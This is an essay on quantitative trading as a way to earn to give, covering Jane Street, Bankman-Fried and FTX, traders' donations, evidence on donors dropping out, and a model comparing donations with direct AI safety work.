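# Quantitative trading as a way to earn and give in effective altruism and AI safety

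## What is earning to give, and how did quantitative trading become its best-known example?

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid job to donate a large part of the pay. The idea took hold within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its main promoter has been 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The best-known way of earning to give became quantitative trading, the use of mathematical models and algorithms to trade financial assets, especially at the New York firm Jane Street. Some people who took this route later funded or joined work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems.

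80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* currently defines the term by three conditions. The person works in a job that pays more than they would otherwise have earned and that they believe is morally neutral or positive. They give away much of the additional income, usually 20–50% of their total pay. They give to organisations they think are highly effective, by which 80,000 Hours means organisations that lack money and work on big, neglected global problems. An earlier definition (80,000 Hours, 2014) included anyone who pursued a high-earning career intending to give 10–80% of their income to highly cost-effective charities, with no condition about harm. Under the current definition, someone who gives a tenth of their income without changing career to raise it is not earning to give.

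The basic argument for earning to give is a comparison of salaries. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer whom 80,000 Hours uses as its main example, earned about $250,000 a year at Google and gave away half. His donations could have paid nearly two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each, and he still had $125,000 to live on. The idea predates effective altruism. In the 18th century John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain, save and give all they could, as long as they did not hurt their neighbours to gain it. Friedrich Engels worked in textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

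### How quantitative trading works

Joe, who had spent four years at an electronic market maker, described the work in *Why consider becoming a trader?*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2013. Market makers are firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell. Most do not try to predict prices. They trade with whoever turns up, and they set their buying price (the bid) slightly below their selling price (the offer).

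Suppose such a firm bids $99.99 for a share and offers it at $100.01. If one investor sells to the firm and another then buys from it, the firm earns two cents and ends up holding nothing. A million of these pairs in a day bring in $20,000. But if the price drops to $99.90 before a buyer arrives, the firm loses nine cents on the share, which wipes out the profit on more than four successful pairs. The trader's skill therefore lies in estimating what the share is worth at each moment, moving the bid and offer to match, and limiting how much the firm holds.

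In arbitrage, a closely related strategy, the trader looks for two assets that should cost the same, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Computers now place most of these orders. Firms divide the work between traders, who develop and oversee the strategies, and engineers, who build the systems that collect data and carry out the trades. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* presents the firm as a research lab that also trades, using strategies driven by neural networks.

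Jane Street is a proprietary trading firm, which means it trades with its own capital and has no outside clients to share the profits with. It also needs few people, since a strategy that works can run on many exchanges at once without many more staff. According to The National's *How FTX recruited pedigree talent but ran sketchy operations*, Jane Street's revenue reached $10.6 billion in the twelve months after the Covid-19 pandemic broke out, and by late 2022 it had a little over 2,000 employees. That is roughly $5 million of revenue per employee. Jane Street can therefore afford to offer very high pay to a 22-year-old who might improve its models, and it needs to because its rivals want to hire the same few graduates.

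### From a lecture to the newspapers

The first public pitch for earning to give was about banking in general. In late 2011, at the height of the Occupy protests, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gave a talk titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker." He and his former student Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours soon afterwards. Dylan Matthews told this story in The Washington Post on 31 May 2013, in an article that Bolder Giving has reprinted. He used an extreme case to explain the view that the amount someone gives matters, not the percentage. Toby Ord, a colleague of MacAskill's, had promised to give away about $1.5 million over his life from an academic salary. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $5 billion in 2010. If Paulson had lived on $30,000 and donated the rest, he could have saved about 3,000 times as many lives in one year as Ord in a lifetime.

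Matthews focused the article on Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm. Trigg lived with three roommates, walked to work and gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and at that time put the cost of saving a life at $2,500. At that figure, half of a $100,000 salary would save twenty lives a year. Trigg traced the idea to Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher who argued in 1972 that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice are obliged to do so. Singer called earning to give more moral than his own career, since most philosophy professors make little difference compared with whoever would otherwise have held the post.

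Matt Wage, one of Singer's students, became the second standard example. He won the prize for the best philosophy thesis of his year at Princeton and had a place at Oxford for postgraduate study, but in 2012 he joined an arbitrage trading firm on Wall Street. Wage reasoned that he would have more to give away as a trader than on a professor's salary, according to Singer's account in Boyer's *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives*. Kristof (2015) told the story in The New York Times that April, in *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay*. Wage told him that he had donated more than $100,000 in 2013, roughly half his pretax income, and planned to continue.

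The sum donated is easier to establish than the good it did. At Trigg's figure of $2,500 per life, $100,000 saves 40 people. At the $3,340 that Kristof quoted two years later, it saves about 30, and at the $5,000 that Kaufman used in 2022, it saves 20. The press stories depended on such estimates, which made the case vivid but also made it look more exact than it was.

Joe's article came out in the same year as the Trigg profile and was more practical. It advised 80,000 Hours readers who wanted to get hired to cut their CV to one page, practise mental arithmetic, and mention any background in poker or chess. Joe thought a good trader could reach a seven-figure bonus within five years. Some of his colleagues set aside 10% of their income for nonprofits, but he did not recommend trading to anyone hoping to meet highly altruistic people.

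By 2017, several people were giving more than a million dollars a year from trading, according to 80,000 Hours' *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year*. Gordon-Brown, a guest on the charity's podcast, had traded in London for three and a half years and donated hundreds of thousands of pounds. He described a geeky, collaborative workplace with little of the aggression people expect of finance.

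None of these accounts names the firm where its subject worked. Jane Street's particular fame came from someone else.

### Bankman-Fried and the road to Jane Street

Sam Bankman-Fried's parents, both Stanford law professors, raised him on utilitarian ethics. He was studying physics at MIT and campaigning against factory farming when he met MacAskill over lunch. Accounts disagree about the year. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a success story written while his fortune was still growing, gives 2013. Fortune (2022) gives 2012, as does MacAskill in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). Tiku (2022), in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, places the meeting in his junior year. He graduated in 2014, so his junior year ran from autumn 2012 to spring 2013 and fits either date. The earlier date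 is more likely, because MacAskill remembers that Bankman-Fried already had his internship when they met again six months later. The internship took place in the summer of 2013.

Accounts also differ on who told Bankman-Fried about Jane Street. Fisher (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex*, credits MacAskill with suggesting the firm. MacAskill recalls learning of the internship afterwards and admiring the initiative. 80,000 Hours says Bankman-Fried heard of Jane Street from other effective altruists he met who were interested in earning to give. This last account has the best support, because the charity recorded something close to it at the time. Its *Studies of career change*, compiled in 2013 and 2014, notes that taking part in the 80,000 Hours community had helped him find the internship. Fisher was writing promotional copy for Sequoia Capital, an investor in Bankman-Fried's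 company, and crediting one lunch with MacAskill made a better story than crediting several acquaintances.

The same records show the network's influence on other students. Andrew Farmer, an MIT mathematics major, had offers in software and quantitative trading. After talks with 80,000 Hours, he chose trading and planned to donate over half his income. Adam Gleave, a computer science student at Cambridge, became more inclined towards finance and accepted a trading internship. 80,000 Hours expected Bankman-Fried to give about £100,000 over three years and then about $1 million a year if he stayed in finance.

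He joined Jane Street full-time after graduating in 2014 and made markets in exchange-traded funds, baskets of assets that trade like a single share. By his own account, he gave about half his salary to animal-welfare groups and organisations that promoted effective altruism. MacAskill found that share plausible but did not know the amount. Fisher lists the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours as the largest recipients, so the charity that had encouraged him to go into trading, and later held him up as a model, was partly funded by his trading income.

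Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017, a decision Fisher explains with a principle from trading. A risk-neutral trader is indifferent between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100, because over many bets the two pay the same on average. Bankman-Fried decided that he should treat his career the same way, since the people he meant to help did not care which donor succeeded. He concluded that a safe job at Jane Street was too cautious.

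He went to California, where he noticed that Bitcoin cost about $15,000 in South Korea and $10,000 in the United States. On paper, a trader could make $5,000 on each coin by buying it in the United States and selling it in South Korea. Currency controls and wary banks made the Korean trade very hard to carry out, but a gap of around 10% in Japan was workable. He founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, to exploit it, and effective altruists supplied nearly everything the firm needed. A Japanese graduate student opened the bank account. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided a good part of a $50 million loan. The first fifteen employees all came from the movement. Fisher's account of the profits deserves some suspicion, given who paid for it, but his description of the staffing matches what Nishad Singh, an early employee, told him: "everything was EA to start with."

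### Where other Jane Street people went

Caroline Ellison, a Jane Street trader and an effective altruist, followed Bankman-Fried to Alameda in 2018 and later ran it. Brett Harrison, who had also worked at Jane Street, led the American arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Bankman-Fried opened in 2019 and that went bankrupt in 2022. The news site Protos, in *How did so many Jane Street traders wind up at FTX?*, on CoinDesk, names three more former Jane Street employees: Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, who went on to run political groups that Sam funded, and Lily Zhang and Duncan Rheingans-Yoo, who ran Modulo Capital, a separate firm into which Alameda put $400 million. Working for Bankman-Fried or receiving money from him is no evidence of a person's ethics, and The National describes Harrison only as a Jane Street alumnus. Other senior staff came from Google, Facebook, Credit Suisse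 and the trading company Susquehanna. Protos found no sign that Jane Street was involved in the misconduct at FTX.

Andrew Critch has the clearest documented path from Jane Street to AI safety. *Andrew J. Critch Resume* (Critch, 2016) lists a job as an algorithmic stock trader at the firm in 2014–15, followed by a research fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on risks from advanced AI. He later moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Critch recounts on his website that he had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches techniques for clearer thinking, before he went to New York, so trading did not bring him into these circles.

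Two of the other traders probably also moved closer to the field. A Matt Wage became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists an Adam Gleave on the same fund's team. The identification is based on their names and ties to the movement. The fund has since closed, and its managers have replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund.

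### Why trading suited the argument

Quantitative trading became the best-known example in large part because traders could give a lot early in their careers. Doctors and lawyers have to wait to build a fortune, and startup founders usually end up with nothing. Wage gave six figures in his first full calendar year of work. In *Earning to give in quantitative trading*, the charity 80,000 Hours writes that there are perhaps only a couple of firms where someone without a graduate degree can earn seven figures relatively quickly, and names Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and D. E. Shaw.

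The firms and the movement were also recruiting the same students. Trading firms want people near the top of a strong mathematics, physics or computer science class, preferably those who enjoy poker. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, MacAskill told the writer Michael Lewis that three in four of the people who sought him out on college visits were young men with a background in mathematics or science. An argument based on expected values and the cost of saving a life was bound to appeal to them.

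Workplace culture helped to some extent. 80,000 Hours thinks "nerdy" workplaces accept large donations more readily than banking or fashion, and giving at Jane Street went well beyond effective altruism. Marginal Revolution's *A big thank you to Jane Street* (2022) thanked people at the firm for more than $20 million in anonymous gifts to Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for ambitious individuals run by the economist Tyler Cowen. But people close to the company told The National that managers would be uncomfortable with employees who formed a clique or promoted a competing calling.

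Trading also seemed harmless. Joe argued that electronic market makers had narrowed the gap between bids and offers, which saves investors money, and that only a small part of algorithmic trading is zero-sum competition among firms. Gordon-Brown thought his work was very likely beneficial. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, leaned the same way with less confidence. The charity itself considers the work probably neutral, but warns that some extremely high-frequency trading may have done damage.

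This is why traders came to stand for earning to give, but they were never typical of the people who do it. 80,000 Hours writes that many people earn to give in standard professional jobs, and that the finance careers and new companies "do not represent the typical case". Kaufman, with his engineer's salary, is closer to the norm. Only four of the 27 career changes that 80,000 Hours chose to publicise in 2013 and 2014 led into quantitative or proprietary trading. The charity was as pleased with some moves away from finance. MacAskill persuaded Jacob Nebel, a Princeton philosophy student, to give up a lucrative hedge fund internship, and Nebel did research for 80,000 Hours instead.

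## How much do traders earn and give, and do they keep giving?

80,000 Hours estimates that quantitative traders start on about $100,000–$300,000 a year and can reach $1 million within a couple of years at the best firms. Partners can earn more than $10 million. 80,000 Hours expects pay to average around $1 million a year over a career at a good firm. Engineers usually earn less than traders, but their pay is steadier.

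Recent figures for Jane Street are higher. *Quantitative Trader*, the firm's advertisement for a job in New York, lists a base salary of $300,000, which is the top of the charity's starting range before any bonus. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026), the firm spent $9.38 billion on pay in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. That is $2.68 million per employee, which implies a staff of about 3,500.

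An applicant should expect to earn much less than $2.68 million, because that figure is a mean and pay in trading is very unequal. To use an invented number, suppose the 100 most senior people at Jane Street averaged $40 million each. They would take $4 billion of the pool, and the other 3,400 employees would average about $1.6 million. Most of those employees would probably earn less than that, since pay is unequal among them too.

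Pay also varies from year to year. The 2024 pool was below $4.7 billion, which would have averaged under $1.35 million each for the same 3,500 people. Most of a trader's income is a discretionary bonus that can shrink or vanish, so a pledge to give a percentage of income is easier to keep in a bad year than a promise to give a charity a fixed sum.

The mean also leaves out everyone the firm turned down and everyone who has left. Similarly, the estimate of $1 million a year applies only to people who can get a job at a good firm and keep it. A student who has a one in ten chance of such a job, and would otherwise earn $150,000, has an expected income of about $235,000 from trying. The odds are again invented, but 80,000 Hours calls these jobs highly competitive and warns that regulation or competition could make the business unprofitable. Many of those who get in don't stay for a full career.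 Bankman-Fried left Jane Street after three years and Critch after about one.

### Jane Street's stake in Anthropic

Some of Jane Street's record profit came from its stake in Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private investments contributed about $830 million to third-quarter trading revenue, the vast majority of it from Anthropic. Jane Street had bought some of its Anthropic shares from the bankrupt estate of FTX, an early investor in the company.

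Journalists disagree about how much Jane Street paid for the shares. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, wrote that it spent $1.34 billion. The Block's 2024 article *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, which drew on the court documents, gave a price of $100 million for 3.3 million shares.

The lower figure is almost certainly right. The estate was selling 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share. At that price, the entire holding of about 44 million shares was worth about $1.33 billion. Grigera Naón therefore seems to have attributed the total paid by all the buyers to Jane Street alone. Her article is also unreliable on the stake's current value, which it gives as $35 billion in the headline and $35 million in the text.

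The stake is another reason for would-be donors not to treat 2025 as a normal year. It also puts traders who fund AI safety in an awkward position, because their bonuses now depend partly on the valuation of a company that builds the technology they worry about.

### What traders have given, and to whom

A trader who earns $1 million a year and gives away half would donate $500,000. Few gifts are on record, and most are smaller than that.

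The most detailed early evidence is in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?*, from about 2014. The charity had found 39 people who planned to earn to give and had changed their careers because of its advice. It picked ten of them at random and asked how much they had donated over the previous three years. They had given £254,741 in total, of which £196,875 (77%) came from one employee of a proprietary trading firm. The median was £1,310. Excluding that donor lowers the mean from £25,474 to £6,430.

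Several of the ten were still students or had just started work, which explains some of the gap. The donors reported the amounts themselves, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people might exaggerate to please an organisation they supported. Even so, one trader gave more than three times as much as everyone else in the sample combined. He expected to give another £937,500 over the next three years, and he had helped persuade a recently retired partner of his firm to support 80,000 Hours.

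His money went to recipients including 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Cambridge centre studies threats to human survival, including advanced AI, so part of this money probably counts as an early gift from a trader to AI safety. The study does not break down the total by recipient, so it is impossible to tell how large that part was.

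Other traders chose global health. Matt Wage's main charities included the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Kristof. Andrew Farmer, the MIT graduate, planned to give £300,000 in three years to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell and to groups that promote effective giving. Bankman-Fried preferred animal welfare and effective altruist organisations.

Wage's later giving is harder to trace. In 2018, an acquaintance commenting on an online forum for effective altruists thought he was still donating about 50%. The Matt Wage who became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 had left the post by May 2021, when EA Funds listed Asya Bergal as chair of a new team. The fund paid for a good deal of AI safety research, but a chair decides how to spend other people's donations, so holding the post isn't evidence that Wage gave the fund his own money.

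The largest sum publicly credited to people at Jane Street, at least $20 million, went to Emergent Ventures, which is not an AI safety programme. Marginal Revolution also thanked them for a "significant sum" for Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research.

Oscar, a former Jane Street trader, has published accounts of his donations, which include AI safety. In *Five years of donating*, he reported at the end of 2024 that he had given 100,000 Australian dollars over his lifetime. He first gave to GiveWell and later switched to the Long-Term Future Fund. He traded in Hong Kong for about four months. Trading paid for only some of his donations, since he also lists an inheritance, a scholarship and a government youth allowance among the sources of his money. He now works in AI safety.

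The records of AI safety organisations add very little evidence about traders' giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Jaan Tallinn's support, publishes a donor's name beside each grant. For 2022 to 2026 it lists Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, and does not identify any of them as a trader. LittleSis, a database of connections among wealthy people and institutions, lists someone with a position at Jane Street as a donor to the fund, but the fund's own table for those years has no matching entry, so the donation is unconfirmed.

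The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors in its 2025 fundraiser. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks 18 of the roughly 50 people who gave about $5,000 or more, but does not mention their jobs. MIRI later received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 45% of its 2022 money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). The rest came from other sources, which may well include traders.

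No public total exists for traders' gifts to AI safety, and one can't be calculated from donor lists that omit occupations or from what a few donors happened to say about their giving.

### Different meanings of value drift

Value drift is a change in a person's goals over time that leads them to give up earlier altruistic plans. People often use the phrase more loosely, and for traders it helps to distinguish three cases.

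In the simplest case, the trader stops giving and keeps the money, which is what most people fear when a 22-year-old promises to donate half of a future fortune.

A donor may also change causes after thinking about it, as Oscar did when he moved from global health to the Long-Term Future Fund. A malaria charity loses the donations, but the donor is as altruistic as before. The same is largely true of donors who leave for direct work. Jeff Kaufman left Google in 2022 to help build a system that monitors wastewater for new pandemics. 80,000 Hours notes that he and his wife now give much less than before and expect most of their impact to come from their work.

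Corruption by wealth or power is a separate problem, because a corrupted donor may keep donating. Bankman-Fried gave away large sums while he was misusing FTX customers' money. Anyone tracking only whether donors kept giving would have counted him as a success until FTX failed.

### How many people stop?

The best-known early figures come from *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018). Joey Savoie listed the people he had met during his first year in the effective altruism movement and checked what they were doing about five years later. He included only those who had been involved for at least six months and had taken a concrete step, such as signing a giving pledge or running a local group. He sorted them by how much of their lives they devoted to the movement, using donations of 50% and 10% as rough guides. Nine of the 16 people at the 50% level remained, as did eight of the 22 at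 the 10% level.

The sample is small and drawn from Savoie's own contacts. He thought the true losses might be greater, because he tended to stay friends with the more dedicated people. He did not count changes of cause. In reply to a commenter, he accepted that some people keep their values but find them harder to act on, for instance after losing a visa. He used "value drift" for these cases as well as for actual changes in values, so his figures measure reduced involvement for any reason.

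Todd (2020) reviewed Savoie's numbers alongside five other datasets in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*. Savoie told him that roughly three-quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved to the 10% level. On that basis, only about two of the 16 had given up altogether. Todd counted people as dropouts if they had left the community and stopped working on anything it considers high-impact.

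| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's contacts at the 50% level | 16 | 5 years | 7 reduced their involvement, about 2 of them completely |
| Savoie's contacts at the 10% level | 22 | 5 years | 14 reduced their involvement |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team (Todd) | 17 | 9 years | 3 dropped out, 2 became less involved |
| Guests at a 2014 retreat (Todd) | 69 | 6 years | about 10 dropped out |
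| Speakers at the same retreat (Todd) | 24 | 6 years | 1 dropped out |
| Respondents to a survey of effective altruists (Todd) | about 1,500 | 4 years | about 40% dropped out |
| 80,000 Hours' most important career changes (Todd) | about 27 | about 2 years | none dropped out |

The survey estimate is indirect. About 1,500 people answered the 2014 survey, but only 885 respondents to the 2018 survey had joined the movement by 2014. Anyone who kept donating but didn't answer the 2018 survey would count as having left.

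Todd concluded that about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected people would become less involved over five years. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life, and he estimated that 40% of its members who had little other contact with the movement would become less involved. He ran 80,000 Hours at the time and judged many of the cases with colleagues who knew the people, so they probably counted somewhat generously. He also pointed out that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, which changed when FTX collapsed two years later.

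None of these samples has separate figures for traders, and the groups with the best retention are the least like them. Twenty of the 24 retreat speakers worked for effective altruist organisations in 2020. Their colleagues, and probably most of their friends, shared their aims, and they might have had to leave their jobs if they abandoned those aims. A trader who stops donating loses nothing at work. A trader who signed a pledge at university and now rarely sees other donors is more like Todd's 40% group than his 10% group.

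Giving What We Can has the most direct evidence on donations. According to its 2014 figures, cited in Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018*, 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% stopped answering messages, though some of the silent members were presumably still giving. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that people are abandoning the pledge faster than the organisation had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. Total donations can therefore stay steady while the number of donors falls.

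The share of donors who keep giving is a poor guide to the share of money that continues, because a few donors give most of the money. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, respondents reported donating $16.1 million in 2018, and 1.3% of the donors gave 57% of it. If one of these large donors stops giving, more money is lost than if dozens of typical donors stop. Successful traders are likely to be among the large donors.

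### Peers, pledges and giving early

80,000 Hours warns that colleagues influence what a trader considers normal, so giving away half a bonus starts to look strange if all their friends are discussing the latest Ferrari. When the charity began, it was very worried that people who planned to earn to give would not donate. It now reports that over ten years it has "seen a lot of people stick to their plans", and credits precautions such as public pledges and like-minded friends.

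That experience is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that nearly everyone breaks their promise to give once the money arrives. But it doesn't show how often people do, because the charity does not say how many people it lost track of, and those who had kept their promises were more likely to stay in touch. The precautions also vary a good deal in strength.

A public pledge makes quitting embarrassing but still possible, and Giving What We Can has lost some of its pledgers. Pledging probably does some good, since several people who now give $1 million or more a year told the organisation that the pledge affects how much they donate. But people who sign pledges were already keener to give, so their giving record would be better than average even if signing had no effect.

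It is also unclear whether friends keep people committed. Todd expected social ties to matter more than declared dedication, and his better-connected groups did stay longer. But organisers invite committed people to speak at retreats, so we can't tell from the speakers' record whether social ties kept them committed. Seeing other donors regularly is still easy and sensible for a trader in New York. They may have to meet outside the office, because Jane Street's managers reportedly dislike cliques.

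Savoie recommended a stronger device, the donor-advised fund. Donors can't take back money they put into this type of account, but they can decide later which charities receive it. This guards against a loss of generosity while letting donors change their minds about causes. It protects only money already paid in, which is a reason to pay in early, or to have the employer send part of each salary straight to charity.

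Suppose a trader sets aside $500,000 for charity at the end of each year for ten years, with a 5% chance each year of abandoning their plans for good. That was Giving What We Can's rough estimate of its losses in 2014. If they donate each sum at once, charities can expect about $3.8 million. If they save everything and decide at the end of the tenth year, charities can expect about $3.0 million plus investment growth, and the savings would have to grow by a little over 5% a year to make up the difference. A donor-advised fund lets the trader commit the money at once and still have it invested. Todd believed that people are less likely to quit the longer they have been involved. If he is right, guarding against quitting matters most in the early years.

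These measures all address the risk that donors stop giving. They do little about corruption, which 80,000 Hours considers more worrying for anyone who might become extremely rich. It recommends that such people have independent-minded advisers who will challenge them, set up formal corporate governance, and let others make some of their donation decisions. Like-minded friends are not enough, since Bankman-Fried had many of them at Alameda.

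## When does a trader's donation do more good than the same person's direct work on AI safety?

The money Jeff Kaufman donated while working at Google could have paid nearly two nonprofit chief executives, but 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that he did more good by working there. There may have been no good chief executives in his areas of interest who needed the money. Kaufman later left Google for direct work, which means working on a problem oneself instead of funding others to do so.

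The comparison also leaves out who else could have done each job. If Kaufman had become a chief executive, he would have taken the place of the next-best candidate, and the nonprofit would have gained only the difference between the two. Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the job about as well, therefore weakens the case for direct work. It strengthens the case for giving through trading, because when a would-be donor turns down Jane Street, the firm hires someone almost as good, who will probably keep the bonus.

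A trader's donations do more good than the same person's work on AI safety only if the trading job does no serious harm, nobody else would have given the money, the money pays for work at least as valuable as the donor's own, and the donor keeps giving. It is especially hard to know what the money will buy, since a safety organisation that has cash but no suitable applicants can't easily turn another $500,000 into research.

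### A formula for one person

Leaving harm aside for now, giving does more good than direct work when

**D × p × m > W**

D is the yearly donation, and p is the chance that the donor keeps giving. The marginal value of money, m, is how much good the next dollar does relative to a dollar given today. W is the amount an organisation would give up each year to have this person instead of the next-best candidate.

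W is usually much smaller than the value of the work. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives an invented example of three candidates who would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year. Each would also take up $100,000 of a manager's time, so their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and $0. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the employer. If both would accept the same salary, W for the best candidate is $50,000 minus $10,000, or $40,000.

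A trader who earns $1 million a year and gives away half would donate an expected $350,000 a year if p is 0.7 and m is 1. These numbers are illustrative, though a p of 0.7 is slightly more cautious than a 5% yearly dropout rate would imply over ten years.

| Candidate for a safety post | W | Better choice if m = 1 (giving is worth $350,000) | Better choice if m = 0.5 (giving is worth $175,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
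| Weak | $50,000 | Trading | Trading |
| Strong | $250,000 | Trading | Safety work |
| Exceptional | $500,000 | Safety work | Safety work |

A single trader is unlikely to halve m by giving. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of effective altruist leaders. It asked how much a new funder could give their organisations in one year before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time. The median answer was $5 million, so another $350,000 would make little difference to a typical organisation in the group. Most of these organisations build the effective altruism community, and AI safety groups might answer differently. Halving m would probably take a very large donor, or many smaller ones giving at about the same time.

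The value of m can also be above 1. 80,000 Hours points out that a successful trader can act as an "angel donor" by funding new projects that larger donors later expand. A trader who knows the field well might find good projects that big foundations have missed. A trader without that knowledge would probably do more good by giving through someone who has it.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

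- **Tax and matching.** Where gifts are fully tax-deductible, donating $500,000 lowers the trader's take-home pay by much less than $500,000, so they may be able to afford a larger D. Some employers also match donations, which can double D.
- **Getting the job.** The example starts from a trading job that many applicants fail to get. W also needs to be multiplied by the chance of getting the safety post.
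- **Researchers who quit.** Safety researchers burn out and change fields too, so it is unfair to discount only the donations.
- **The runner-up's next job.** If the runner-up goes on to do useful safety work elsewhere, the field gains more from the hire than the employer's W suggests.
- **Training.** A mathematics graduate may need a year or more to become useful in safety research, whereas a trading firm pays from the first month.

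Timing also matters. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how large a donation in three years would have to be to match $100,000 given immediately. The median answer implied about $156,000, a discount rate of 16% a year. At that rate, $350,000 given in five years is worth only about $167,000 now. 80,000 Hours had very little confidence in the result, and the leader of an organisation about to run out of cash will give a high rate regardless of what is best for the field.

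### What have organisations said a hire is worth?

The discount-rate question came from surveys that 80,000 Hours ran mostly at a leaders' meeting in Oakland. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents, from groups including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. The next round, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37, including one each from OpenAI and DeepMind. Not everyone answered every question.

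Both surveys asked how much money an organisation would need to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for it or anyone else for three years. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked what sum would make an organisation indifferent between its first and second choice of applicant, which is much closer to W.

| Survey | What respondents were valuing | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 (median) | Not losing a recent hire for three years | $250,000 | $1 million |
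| 80,000 Hours, 2018 (median) | Not losing a recent hire for three years | $450,000 | $3 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 (mean) | First-choice applicant over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 (mean) | Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1.45 million |

Spread over three years, the 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior one. The donations of the trader in the example would exceed the first figure but fall far short of the second. But these figures are weak evidence about W, because losing a trained colleague hurts an organisation more than hiring the runner-up would, since the organisation then has to search again and train someone new.

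80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the answers. Most people had spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and some may have been influenced by the previous year's results. Organisations that found it easy to raise money had little reason to value more of it, so a high figure from one of them is a reason to donate elsewhere and doesn't show that working there does more good than donating in general. In 2019, 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on the precise numbers when choosing a career.

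In the 2018 survey, eighteen people also estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was $2.5 million. Donating $350,000 a year for ten years would total $3.5 million, although most of the money would arrive late. The question was about someone who would otherwise not be in the community at all, so the estimates don't account for replaceability.

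The 2024 figures suit the formula better, but the question did not specify how long the person would stay. If respondents assumed one year, an average senior hire is worth more than the trader's $350,000. If they assumed three, the senior figure falls to about $152,000 a year, and the trader's donation is worth slightly more even with m at 0.5. A junior hire is worth less than the donation in both cases. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, and answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A few very large values also pull the means above a typical organisation's answer.

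A person can get a better answer than these averages provide by asking the organisations they most admire, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Someone who could donate $30,000 a year can ask whether an organisation would rather have the money or have them on staff, donating nothing. A charity may flatter a potential donor, so its answer is more reliable if it has already seen the person's work.

### What safety organisations are short of now

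More recent evidence suggests that W is low for most junior applicants and high for a few experienced people. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but the programmes were still expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026. An organisation hiring a junior researcher should therefore have several good candidates, and its second choice may be nearly as good as its first.

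Many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that too few applicants meet their standard. Extra money for such a programme might pay for better teaching or more outreach, but it wouldn't automatically produce more researchers.

Hiring managers describe a similar shortage at a higher level. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten of them for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They had most trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. Candidates could show a strong record through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. A trader who has run a team or built complicated systems may already have part of what these managers want, which a new graduate with high marks in mathematics may lack.

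For people who still need to learn the field, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists the training that 38 leaders of AI organisations recommended. They recommended BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and the MATS Program. Before resigning, a trader could take a short course to find out whether the work suits them.

### Who should trade and who should do safety work?

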